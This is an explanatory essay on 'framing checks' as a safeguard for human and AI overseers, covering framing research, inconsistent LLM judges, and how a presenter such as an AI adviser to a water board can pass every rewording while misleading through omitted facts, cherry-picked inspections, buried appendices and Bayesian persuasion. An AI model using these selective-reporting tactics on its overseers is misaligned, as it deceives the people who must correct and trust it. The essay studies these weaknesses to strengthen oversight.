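# Why a judgement that survives every reframing can still be manipulated: selected facts, omissions and emphasis

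## What is a framing check, and what can it catch?

A framing effect is a change in someone's decision caused by the wording of a choice when the choice itself is the same. Psychologists have studied these effects for more than forty years, mostly by giving people short written problems and varying a phrase. This research is useful for overseeing AI because people now base many decisions on AI-written material that they cannot easily check. One proposed safeguard is to present the same question to people in several wordings and accept their judgement only if it does not change.

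We call this procedure a framing check, and a judgement passes if the verdict is the same in every wording tried. The presenter is the person or AI system that prepares the material. The judge is the person, group or model that gives the verdict. A human who judges an AI system is also its overseer.

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 read the same story, but were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody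 would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people value outcomes. The words "saved" and "die" set the reference point from which people see an outcome as a gain or a loss, and each additional unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer a sure 200 to a one-in-three chance of 600. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain ones.

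These students violated a principle called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, states that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Two descriptions count as the same problem if the person deciding would, on reflection, agree that they are. Most theories of choice assume invariance without stating it. The next section covers whether rationality requires it.

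Expertise seems to offer little protection against framing. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study where people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 out of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, others that 10 out of 100 die. More people chose radiation, which kills nobody during treatment, when they read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students trained in statistics than among clinic patients.

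Framing checks are attractive for oversight because they can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. The 1981 paper offers an analogy. When a traveller in the mountains sees two peaks change their apparent order of height as the road turns, he knows that at least one impression was wrong, even if he has no idea which peak is higher. Overseers of capable AI systems often have no answer key either, so a test that exposes even some errors without one is worth having.

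### Equivalence and emphasis

People use the word "framing" for two rather different things, and the check depends on keeping them apart.

Equivalence framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent words, as in the disease problem. Emphasis framing draws attention to some considerations rather than others. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson give the example of a speaker who describes a hate-group rally in terms of free speech, and an audience that then judges the rally on that basis. Another speaker might talk about public safety. Neither speaker has said anything false, but their descriptions are not logically equivalent.

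A listener who changes her mind when the talk turns from free speech to the chance of violence may have a good reason, since she is now weighing something new. It is much harder to find a reason for changing her mind between "200 saved" and "400 die". A strict framing check therefore uses only equivalence framings. Druckman and Nelson call framing one of the primary ways elites influence what citizens think, but they mean emphasis framing, which a strict check does not test.

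### Why wording gives a presenter power

Much of the psychology suggests that people often have no settled preference for a badly worded question to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise a long line of work on constructed preferences, going back to Paul Slovic and others, which holds that people often form a ranking of the options only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In one of their examples, a person rated a chatbot's neutral answer to the question whether Kanye West is a good role model. The person gave the same answer 87 points out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating plausibly depended on which of these came to mind.

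If a judge forms the preference while reading, whoever writes the text helps shape it. Presenters have long known this. Tversky and Kahneman describe a dispute, reported by the economist Richard Thaler, over passing some of the cost of card payments on to shoppers. Credit-card industry representatives asked for the price difference to be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The amount is the same, but shoppers accept missing a discount more easily than paying a surcharge, because a surcharge feels like a loss and a missed discount only like a forgone gain.

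The judge is unlikely to notice any of this. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people with a definite preference are normally unaware that another framing exists or that it might have changed their preference. They would also want their preference not to depend on the framing, and a framing check tests whether it does.

### The check, step by step

Suppose that an AI adviser asks a water board to approve a repair plan for an ageing dam, an example that later sections will return to. The adviser describes the plan as 99% safe, but it could equally have said that the plan carries a 1% risk of failure. A framing check on the board's decision would work as follows.

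1. Fix the facts and the question. The facts are the evidence shown, meaning everything the adviser has put before the board. The question is whether to approve this plan. Neither may change from here on.
2. Write several wordings of the same material. "99% safe" and "1% risk of failure" are the obvious pair. Someone other than the adviser should confirm that they are equivalent.
3. Collect a verdict on each wording separately, so that no answer influences another.
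4. Compare the verdicts.
5. If they agree, the decision passes. If they differ, reject it or find out why.

In symbols, let J(E, q, f) be the verdict that a judge gives on evidence shown E, question q and framing f. The check tries framings f₁, f₂, …, fₙ while holding E and q constant, and the decision passes if

J(E, q, f₁) = J(E, q, f₂) = … = J(E, q, fₙ).

Only f ever moves, and that is the root of the blind spot that a later section examines.

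Several of these steps are harder than they look, including choosing which wordings to test. Switching between gains and losses is one way to reframe a risk, but Tversky and Kahneman describe others. In an unpublished study that they cite, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked about a vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it better when it was described as full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. An adviser could make a dam repair sound better in the same way, by describing it as the complete removal of one cause of failure. A check that tried only "safe" and "risk of failure" would not test this description.

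In the disease problem, different people read the two versions. A board has only one set of members, and a member who remembers saying yes on Monday may say yes on Tuesday to be consistent. This worry is real but perhaps smaller than it seems, because a check on a single judge can still catch some inconsistent answers. Tversky and Kahneman also gave 205 people three gambling problems in varying order. Two of the three had identical outcomes and probabilities. One offered a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The other offered a 25% chance of reaching a second round, with a choice there between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Fewer than half of the 205 gave matching answers to these two, although each person had both problems.

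Using different people for each wording makes the effect of the wording harder to isolate, because people disagree anyway. In the disease problem, two respondents drawn at random, one from each group, will disagree about 62% of the time. But two respondents from the same group, who read the same words, will disagree 40% of the time in the "saved" group and 34% in the "die" group, or 37% on average. Only the remaining 25 points come from the wording.

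If a share p₁ of judges approves under one wording and p₂ under the other, disagreement across wordings exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². In the disease problem, this excess is 0.5², or 0.25. With a framing effect of ten percentage points, it is only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing verdicts two at a time. Comparing p₁ with p₂ directly is better, but it requires more verdicts than a small board can gather.

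A failed check shows the board that something is wrong, but not which verdict to keep. Sometimes comparing the versions side by side settles it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions about money at once, and 73% picked a pair of options that was strictly worse than another available pair. When a different group saw the pairs already added up, everyone chose the better one. Comparing versions doesn't settle the disease problem, and people who discover that they have contradicted themselves often don't know how to resolve it. If the water board finds that it approves a plan described as 99% safe but refuses the same plan described as having a 1% risk of failure, it might have to ask what level of risk it is willing to accept.

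### What the check has caught so far

The political scientist James Druckman reported the most relevant experiments on people in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). He gave participants classic framing problems, and some also read the opposite wording before they answered. This counter-framing shrank the framing effects and often removed them. So did discussion in groups whose members had read different versions. These experiments were not framing checks, because participants saw the second wording before deciding, and a check compares decisions made separately. But the results suggest that much of what a check is meant to detect depends on the judge hearing only one wording. They also suggest that a board that fails a check could show every member both versions and vote again.

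The evidence for AI judges is more direct. Developers now use language models to grade the output of other models. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges by asking each question in a positive and a negated form, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A judge that answers yes to the first should answer no to the second. The questions covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and jailbreaks (responses that give real help towards a prohibited goal). All 14 judges contradicted themselves some of the time, and some answered yes to both forms. The average rate of contradiction ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest LLaMA model.

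These figures give a minimum error rate for each judge without an answer key. When a judge answers yes to both forms, or no to both, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on 66% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 33% of its answers. For GPT-5-mini, the minimum is just under 3%. The true rate can be much higher, because a judge can also get both answers in a pair wrong without contradicting itself.

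The averages conceal wide variation. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items and 71% of the toxicity items, so consistency on one kind of question is weak evidence of consistency on another. The models also leaned in different directions, the LLaMA models towards yes and the OpenAI models towards no. Hwang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found that a judge would often defend both of its contradictory answers, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that a verdict is stable.

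This result applies only partly to "99% safe" and "1% risk of failure". As Hwang and colleagues point out, the experiment covered only negation, and a small model that fails on "non-toxic" may simply be bad at negatives. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the better ones failed often enough to matter in a system that grades millions of outputs.

A framing check needs a baseline, because a model may change its verdict even when the text stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models assigned blame in the original disputes and in versions altered in various ways. Trivial alterations, such as a change of weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. But the models also changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of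 cases when given the unaltered text again. Without that baseline, someone running the check would have attributed the flips to the wording, when they were mostly noise.

Retelling the dispute from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above the noise. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict held steady under trivial edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. A check made up of trivial edits would have passed all of those. How much confidence a pass justifies depends heavily on which wordings the checker tried.

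These flips are hard to interpret for two reasons. Dropping the narrator's "I" may change what a reader infers about the situation, so a retelling may not be a pure equivalence framing, although two reviewers who audited 100 altered texts agreed that each kept the core conflict. The flips also clustered in disputes that were already morally ambiguous, so a failed check may mean that a presenter's wording swayed the judgement, or only that the case was close. The board would want to investigate either way, but it should not take a failure as proof of manipulation.

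The procedure for asking mattered even more than the text. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the procedure, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, structured versions of it agreed with each other just 67.6% of the time. A framing check therefore has to keep the procedure fixed, along with the facts and the question, or the comparison means very little.

No published trial seems to have tried a framing check on human overseers of AI. The nearest thing is a reanalysis by Ghafouri and colleagues of ratings collected for AI safety research, in which people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harm. Some people had scored two differently worded requests for what the researchers considered the same thing. Of 281 such pairs of scores, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for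 steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The 16.7% figure is suggestive but not reliable, because it rests on only three pairs of requests, and the requests within a pair can differ in substance. In one pair, one request is about which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other is about where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though almost everyone rated both as harmless, so the pair can hardly have inflated the figure. The reactor requests also differ slightly, since one involves ignoring an alarm and the other disabling a shutdown.

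People, like models, also give noisy ratings. In a second dataset, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The harm ratings include no repeats with identical wording, so nobody can yet say how much of the 16.7% is due to the change in wording and how much would have appeared if the same people had rated the same words twice.

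## Does a sound judgement have to stay the same under every framing?

The case for requiring stability starts from the fact that describing a thing differently does not change it. Whether a repaired dam will hold depends on its concrete, its foundations and the water behind it, and none of these changes when an adviser replaces "99% safe" with "1% risk of failure". A board that approves under one description and refuses under the other must be responding to something besides the dam. Physicists rely on a similar principle. They can describe a moving object in any coordinates, and some make the sums much easier, but if the predicted landing place depends on the choice, someone has made a mistake.

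Logic seems to lead to the same conclusion. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. Anything that follows from one also follows from the other, so both seem to give a judge the same grounds for a decision. Tversky and Kahneman thought no theory of rational choice could give up invariance. Because people plainly violate it, they concluded that no single theory could describe both how people choose and how they should choose.

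Both arguments have a gap. The argument from truth works for questions of fact, but a board deciding whether to approve a plan also has to weigh safety against cost. The argument from logic concerns what follows from a statement, but a judge also learns that somebody chose to make that statement.

### What a choice of words tells a listener

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that logical equivalence is too weak a standard for deciding when two wordings should lead to the same judgement, because a speaker's choice of wording can itself convey information. They call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. A cup filled to the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it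 half empty if it was full a moment ago, so that description gives a listener a hint about what the cup held before.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, describe an experiment that tested whether listeners take the hint. Each participant sat in front of two cups, one full of water and one empty. The experimenter asked the participant, "just to get things started", to pour water from one cup into the other and put "a half-full cup" on a marked square. Other participants heard "a half-empty cup". Both cups now held the same amount, so either one met the request, but participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty one. The same thing happened with quarter-full and three-quarters-full cups. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants did not know what the experiment was testing.

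Another of their experiments measured how speakers choose between equivalent descriptions. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that unlikely results came up often enough to study. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the result as black three times out of six, compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

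Suppose a listener knows that the speaker rolled one of these two dice, each equally likely, and hears that black came up three times out of six. She should put the probability that the die had one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears instead that white came up three times out of six, the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, and a rational listener still draws different conclusions from them. In general, if a speaker is more likely to use wording A when some condition C holds than when it does not, and the only alternative is wording B, then

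P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B).

If C matters to the decision, a listener who ignores the wording discards evidence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this account with the older view that "75% lean" beef simply has nicer associations than "25% fat". On the newer account, "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. An engineer who mentions a 1% risk of failure may likewise be hinting that most repairs are safer. A board member who doesn't know the usual failure rate, and trusts the engineer, has good reason to take that hint into account.

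There is decent evidence that such inferences can produce framing effects. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, review a 2017 study by Leong and others about a basketball player. People valued him more if they read that he "made 40% of shots" than if they read that he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group saw one of these guesses along with both percentages, so the player's description favoured neither frame. They still valued him more when the guess came from someone who had read "made". Basketball experts, who presumably knew what was typical, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

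This suggests that telling the board how often such repairs fail would be an easy way to improve the framing check, because members would have less to guess from the wording.

A speaker's choice of wording can also leak the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe one of two research teams, one brilliant and one hopeless, that had the same success rate. People were much more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes. A positive description therefore works as an implicit recommendation, which makes it useful to a presenter who wants approval. In an unpublished experiment that Sher and McKenzie report, people told to promote the safe option in the disease problem chose the "saved" wording more often than people told to promote the gamble. Such a recommendation is only as reliable as the speaker, and an overseer runs a framing check because she can't assume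 the presenter is honest.

The check has an advantage over ordinary conversation because the person running it can assign the wordings at random. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this makes the wording uninformative. A judge who knows about the random assignment has no reason to read anything into "1% risk of failure". She may still do so out of habit, as the people pouring water apparently did, but the change in her verdict is then much harder to defend.

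Leakage is a weaker defence of the disease problem. Both programmes are worded in the same way, so a hint in the wording would have to favour one over the other. Sher and McKenzie had people read complete descriptions, state a preference and then write their own versions for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble in mixed terms whichever option they preferred, so the result doesn't apply straightforwardly to the original problem. Sher and McKenzie call this work preliminary, and McKenzie and colleagues still regarded the connection as unproven in 2025.

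### When neither answer is wrong

Even when the wordings carry the same information, a change of verdict shows an error only if one option was better than the other. McKenzie and colleagues argue that often neither option is better. Standard theories of choice assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why a rational person's values should be that precise.

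To adapt one of their examples, suppose the water board scores repair plans for safety and affordability, and considers a point of safety worth between two and three points of affordability. Plan X scores 5 on both. Plan Y scores 4 for safety and 6 for affordability, so it gives up a point of safety for only one point of affordability, and X is better. Plan Z scores 4 for safety and 7.5 for affordability. Compared with X, it gains 2.5 points of affordability for the point of safety it loses, which is a good trade if safety counts double and a bad one if it counts triple. The board's values don't settle whether X or Z is better, so if one wording leads it to X and another to Z, neither choice is a mistake.

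If the board were exactly indifferent, any small improvement to either plan would make the board prefer that plan. Here, raising Z's affordability from 7.5 to 7.6 still leaves the board without a preference. Exact ties should be rare among complicated options, but gaps like this could be common.

A judge with complete preferences can also change verdicts harmlessly when two options are nearly equal. A passing mood or a misread line may decide the choice, and little is lost either way. This may partly explain why van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed their verdicts mostly in disputes that were already ambiguous.

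Changes of judgement that do no harm one at a time can still give a presenter a lot of control. An adviser that brings a board twenty close decisions and chooses the wording each time might get its preferred answer in all twenty, without the board making any identifiable error. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choices that are fine individually can be bad in combination, though they doubt that the laboratory examples have many counterparts in ordinary life. Their doubt is less reassuring when the same adviser words a long series of decisions.

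### Bermúdez's argument

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) challenges invariance in *Rational framing effects*. He argues that people can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same outcome.

His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who can free his becalmed fleet only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

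Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical. In a true cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can never settle on an option because she always likes another one better. Bermúdez denies that Agamemnon's preferences form such a cycle, because he thinks people always choose between outcomes under some description.

Bermúdez's argument that they are rational runs roughly as follows. Real decisions rarely come with a complete list of options and consequences, so people have to work out what is at stake. They prefer things for reasons, and some reasons are easy to see under one description but very hard to see under another. Anyone who wants to consider all the reasons must therefore consider the act under more than one description, and may value it differently under each. Bermúdez concludes that if this conflict results from proper deliberation, it is as rational as that deliberation.

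He does not extend this defence to the classic laboratory effects, where he says people usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent and back-pedal when told. McKenzie and colleagues have evidence that many people do not back-pedal. In one experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". The researchers then showed participants the two versions side by side and explained that only the framing differed, but just 15% of all participants changed their ratings. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had rated it differently averaged 6.4, and the rest averaged 3.3. Hearing arguments for and against invariance made little difference, though McKenzie and colleagues warn that the wording of those arguments may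 have mattered.

In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, one of 27 commentaries the journal published on Bermúdez's article, Sher and McKenzie accept his main conclusion but would base it on incomplete preferences. They draw a comparison with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. His duties as a son and as a citizen lead to opposite rankings of his options, and he has no further principle for deciding between them. Sher and McKenzie agree that he should look at the choice from both perspectives, but add that a full account would have to explain how to reconcile them, which the leading formal models don't try to do.

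Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022), in *Even simple framing effects are rational*, criticise Bermúdez for conceding too much. They think he neglects the social setting in which people interpret each other's words, and that this setting makes even simple framing effects reasonable. Less sympathetic commentators asked whether people choose their frames rationally, given how much circumstances limit the choice. This worry is especially relevant to oversight because a judge may see only the side that a presenter picked, unlike Agamemnon, who looks at his own dilemma from two sides.

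Agamemnon can have mixed feelings about killing Iphigenia, but he must either kill her or spare her. If his choice depends on which description of the act he heard last, he has hardly weighed both fairly. Bermúdez gives a good reason to show a judge several descriptions before she decides, but he less clearly gives a reason to accept a verdict that changes when she sees them one at a time.

His two descriptions also differ in content. Someone who heard only that Agamemnon was murdering his daughter would not learn about the goddess or the fleet. The descriptions are therefore closer to emphasis framings, like the free-speech and public-safety accounts of the hate-group rally. Requiring the same verdict on both accounts of the rally would favour judges who ignore the information they are given.

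### What a failed check means

A verdict should have to stay the same only across wordings that carry the same information. In the notation of the previous section, let I(f) be whatever a judge can reasonably infer from the presenter's choice of wording f. It is fair to require J(E, q, f₁) = J(E, q, f₂) only when I(f₁) = I(f₂). Even then, a difference between the verdicts proves that one is wrong only if the judge's evidence and values favour one answer.

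It is hard to make two wordings imply the same information, because what a wording implies depends on what the listener already knows. *On glasses half full or half empty* (Caamaño-Alegre, 2021) cites experiments in which the framing effect disappeared once people saw both halves of the description, such as "75% full" and "25% empty". A checker can't put both halves in every test wording, because the wordings would then be almost identical. The full description is better kept for a second vote after a judgement fails the test.

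False alarms may outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 presentations are manipulative and 6 of those fail the check. Another 18 fail among the 90 honest ones, because of close calls, noise or wordings that carried different hints. Then only 6 of the 24 failures, or one in four, involve manipulation.

The board can narrow down why the verdict flipped. It can repeat the original wording to measure how much the verdict varies by chance, and give everyone the usual failure rate to remove the most obvious hint. It can also ask whether the verdict would still flip if the plan were substantially safer or cheaper. If it would, a close call is a poor explanation, and the wording probably has more influence than it should. The board would need other evidence to determine whether the adviser chose that wording for its effect.

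## How can a judgement be stable across framings and still be wrong?

The check changes only the wording of a report, so it can find only the errors that wording causes. If the adviser leaves out an inspection that found a crack in the dam's foundations, every rewording leaves it out too, and the board approves the plan each time without knowing about the crack. Passing the check may then lead the board to stop looking, whereas a failure would at least have given it something to investigate.

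The argument is easiest to state exactly for a judge who gives a probability instead of a yes or no. As before, J(E, q, f) is her judgement on evidence shown E, question q and framing f. Let A be all the relevant facts, and let g(E, q) be her average judgement over every equivalent wording of E. Her distance from the judgement she would reach on all the facts then splits into two parts:

J(E, q, f) − g(A, q) = [J(E, q, f) − g(E, q)] + [g(E, q) − g(A, q)].

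The first bracket is the error due to wording. It changes with f, so a check that varies f can detect it. The second bracket is the error due to the evidence. It does not contain f, so rewording cannot reveal it. Rewording cannot reveal an error in q either, as a later section explains.

If a judge is completely immune to wording, her first bracket is always zero, so she passes the check whatever the adviser puts in E. She is certain to pass whether the report is fair or misleading, so her pass is no evidence of which kind she read.

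This definition of framing is arguably too narrow. The post *truthseeking processes tend to be frame invariant* uses "frame" for whatever leads people to ask certain questions about a thing and treat certain aspects of it as important. On this view, a good truth-seeker explores a question in the same way whichever frame she starts from. A board that did this would ask for the full inspection record however the adviser's report opened, and it would be much harder to fool. But comparing the board's verdicts on a fixed set of documents does not test how it investigates.

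### Three ways the evidence can mislead

The simplest way is omission. The crack in the foundations is one omitted fact that would have changed the verdict. An option can also be left out. A board that compares repairing the dam with doing nothing may never learn that it could also make the dam safe by keeping the water lower.

A selection of facts can mislead even when no single missing fact matters much. Suppose engineers made ten independent inspections to check whether the repair plan is sound. Four were favourable and six unfavourable. The board initially thinks the plan is as likely to be sound as not (odds of 1 to 1). Each favourable inspection doubles those odds, and each unfavourable one halves them.

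- On the full record, the odds are 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4, or 1 to 4. The probability that the plan is sound is 20%.
- On the four favourable inspections alone, the odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, and the probability is 94%.

The adviser reports only the four. It can write that they found the plan sound, or that they found it free of serious faults. A board that takes the report at face value reaches 94% whatever the wording, so it passes the check. Its error of 74 percentage points comes entirely from the evidence.

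None of the six missing inspections would have made much difference alone. Adding one of them to the report lowers the board's confidence that the plan is sound from 94% to 89%. If the board approves any plan it considers at least 75% likely to be sound, it would need to see three of them before it changed its mind. So someone looking for a single crucial fact that the adviser hid would not find one.

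Taking the four inspections at face value means assuming the adviser picked them without regard to their results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin biased two to one, either towards heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

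Zack Davis worked out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. If the speaker would have reported those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%. The speaker's sentence is the same in both cases, so a listener can't learn which case she is in by rewording it. She may be able to infer something from what the speaker did not mention, as the next section discusses.

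More evidence makes it easier to mislead a judge if the presenter controls which parts the judge sees. Davis gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will still produce about a hundred tails, enough to make the coin look biased towards tails. In the dam example, an unsound plan has a one in three chance of passing each inspection. After thirty inspections it will have about ten favourable results, and a board that sees only those will be 99.9% sure that the plan is sound. If the board saw the full record, it would be about 0.1% sure. An AI adviser that can run thousands of simulations of the dam would have many more results to select from.

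A one-sided selection can also make a report more likely to pass when wording does affect the judge. Suppose the less flattering wording halves the board's odds, as one unfavourable inspection would. The report with four favourable inspections still leaves the board at 8 to 1, or 89%, so it approves under both wordings. Now suppose an adviser on a better plan reports all ten of its inspections, six favourable and four unfavourable. The odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, and the board approves, but the less flattering wording cuts them to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the board refuses. The misleading report therefore passes the check and the honest one fails, even though the honest one describes the better plan. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts flip mostly in ambiguous disputes fits this pattern, since a one-sided selection makes a close case look clear.

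The remaining way to mislead is to show every fact but give some more prominence than their weight justifies. Suppose the adviser reports all ten inspections, with the four favourable ones on the first page and the six unfavourable ones in an appendix table. A careful board would still be 20% confident. A hurried board might give each inspection in the appendix a quarter of its proper weight. The six then count for one and a half halvings of the odds instead of six, the odds come to 2^(4 − 1.5), or about 5.7 to 1, and the board is 85% confident, even though the adviser has disclosed every inspection.

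### Which kinds of emphasis would a second version expose?

A framing check can catch the appendix trick if one of its versions changes the order of the inspections. With the six unfavourable inspections on the first page and the four favourable ones in the appendix, the same hurried board reaches odds of 1 to 32, or 3%. The board approves one version and refuses the other, although both contain the same ten inspections.

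AI judges seem to have some of this weakness. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models read it in three rounds, starting with the evidence most favourable to either the prosecution or the defence. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' judgements as partially invariant to the order. The two orders can be compared fairly only after the last round, when both groups have read the same evidence. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are more than a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

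Describing something in more detail can also make it more prominent. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examines how the weights people give to their objectives change when those objectives are split into finer parts. An objective may gain weight simply because it takes up more lines. For example, an adviser could list the benefits of a repair as stronger concrete, better drainage, new gates and a longer working life, and put all the drawbacks under "cost". A checker can group the four benefits under one heading and see whether the verdict changes, but cannot split "cost" unless the report lists its parts.

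The same difficulty arises with emphasis framing in general. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* observes that equivalence frames can usually be applied to any issue, because most political issues involve numbers that can be stated in more than one way. A checker can turn "99% safe" into "1% risk of failure" without knowing anything about dams. But to write a version that emphasises what the adviser played down, the checker has to know what else matters. If the adviser discusses only jobs and electricity, the checker won't learn about the village downstream by rewording the report.

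A second version exposes emphasis that comes from order, layout or grouping if the checker thinks to vary them, but not emphasis that depends on material outside the report. Repetition can also create emphasis. If the adviser cites four favourable reports that all rest on one inspection, the board may count that inspection four times. Merging the four would reveal this only to a checker who knows they share a source, which the adviser may not have mentioned.

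### Steering a perfectly rational judge

In all these examples the board makes a mistake, either trusting a selection or skimming an appendix. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a fully rational judge can be manipulated.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts.) The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. He must report the result truthfully, whatever it is.

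If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is less than 50%. If he investigates so thoroughly that the truth always comes out, she convicts the guilty 30%. But he can do better with a cruder test that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates some of the innocent. Let x be the share of innocent defendants whom it incriminates. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

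0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and all of them get an incriminating result, as does a fraction x of the innocent. A defendant with an incriminating result is at least 50% likely to be guilty as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise x as far as 3/7. The judge then convicts everyone with an incriminating result, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, or 60% of defendants.

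In a group of 100 defendants, the test clears 40 who are all innocent and incriminates the other 60, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 innocent. The textbook chapter *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as pooling innocent defendants with guilty ones, while keeping enough guilty people in the pool that the judge still wants to convict.

No truthful test can get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Her beliefs after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with, because a rational person cannot expect evidence to move her in one direction overall. If she convicts a share c of defendants and thinks each is at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5c can be at most 0.3, so c can be at most 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor cannot gain more through other forms of communication, including those where he can lie. The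 judge's rationality therefore limits the prosecutor's power a good deal, a protection the board lacked when it trusted its adviser's selection.

The judge knows the test's error rates and knows that the prosecutor chose the test to get as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor has not hidden any results. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Their prosecutor can obey that rule fully, because he decides which evidence to create.

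Rewording the result would not affect this judge, because she responds only to how probable the result is if the defendant is guilty and how probable it is if he is innocent. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models wording and evidence as separate tools. The wording sets the judge's starting belief, which she then updates rationally on the evidence. A presenter who has to keep the wording fixed can still choose the evidence that suits him best. A presenter whose judge passes every framing check is in roughly the same position.

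Dütting and colleagues also found that choosing the best wording for fixed evidence is computationally hard in general, while choosing the wording and the evidence together tends to be easier. One reason is that small changes in belief can have large effects. If some wording lowered the judge's starting belief from 30% to 29%, the prosecutor's test would leave her just under 49% sure of guilt, and she would convict nobody. He could fix this by making the test slightly stricter, but only if he controls it. These are worst-case results in a simple model, and they don't show how much a real presenter gains from wording alone.

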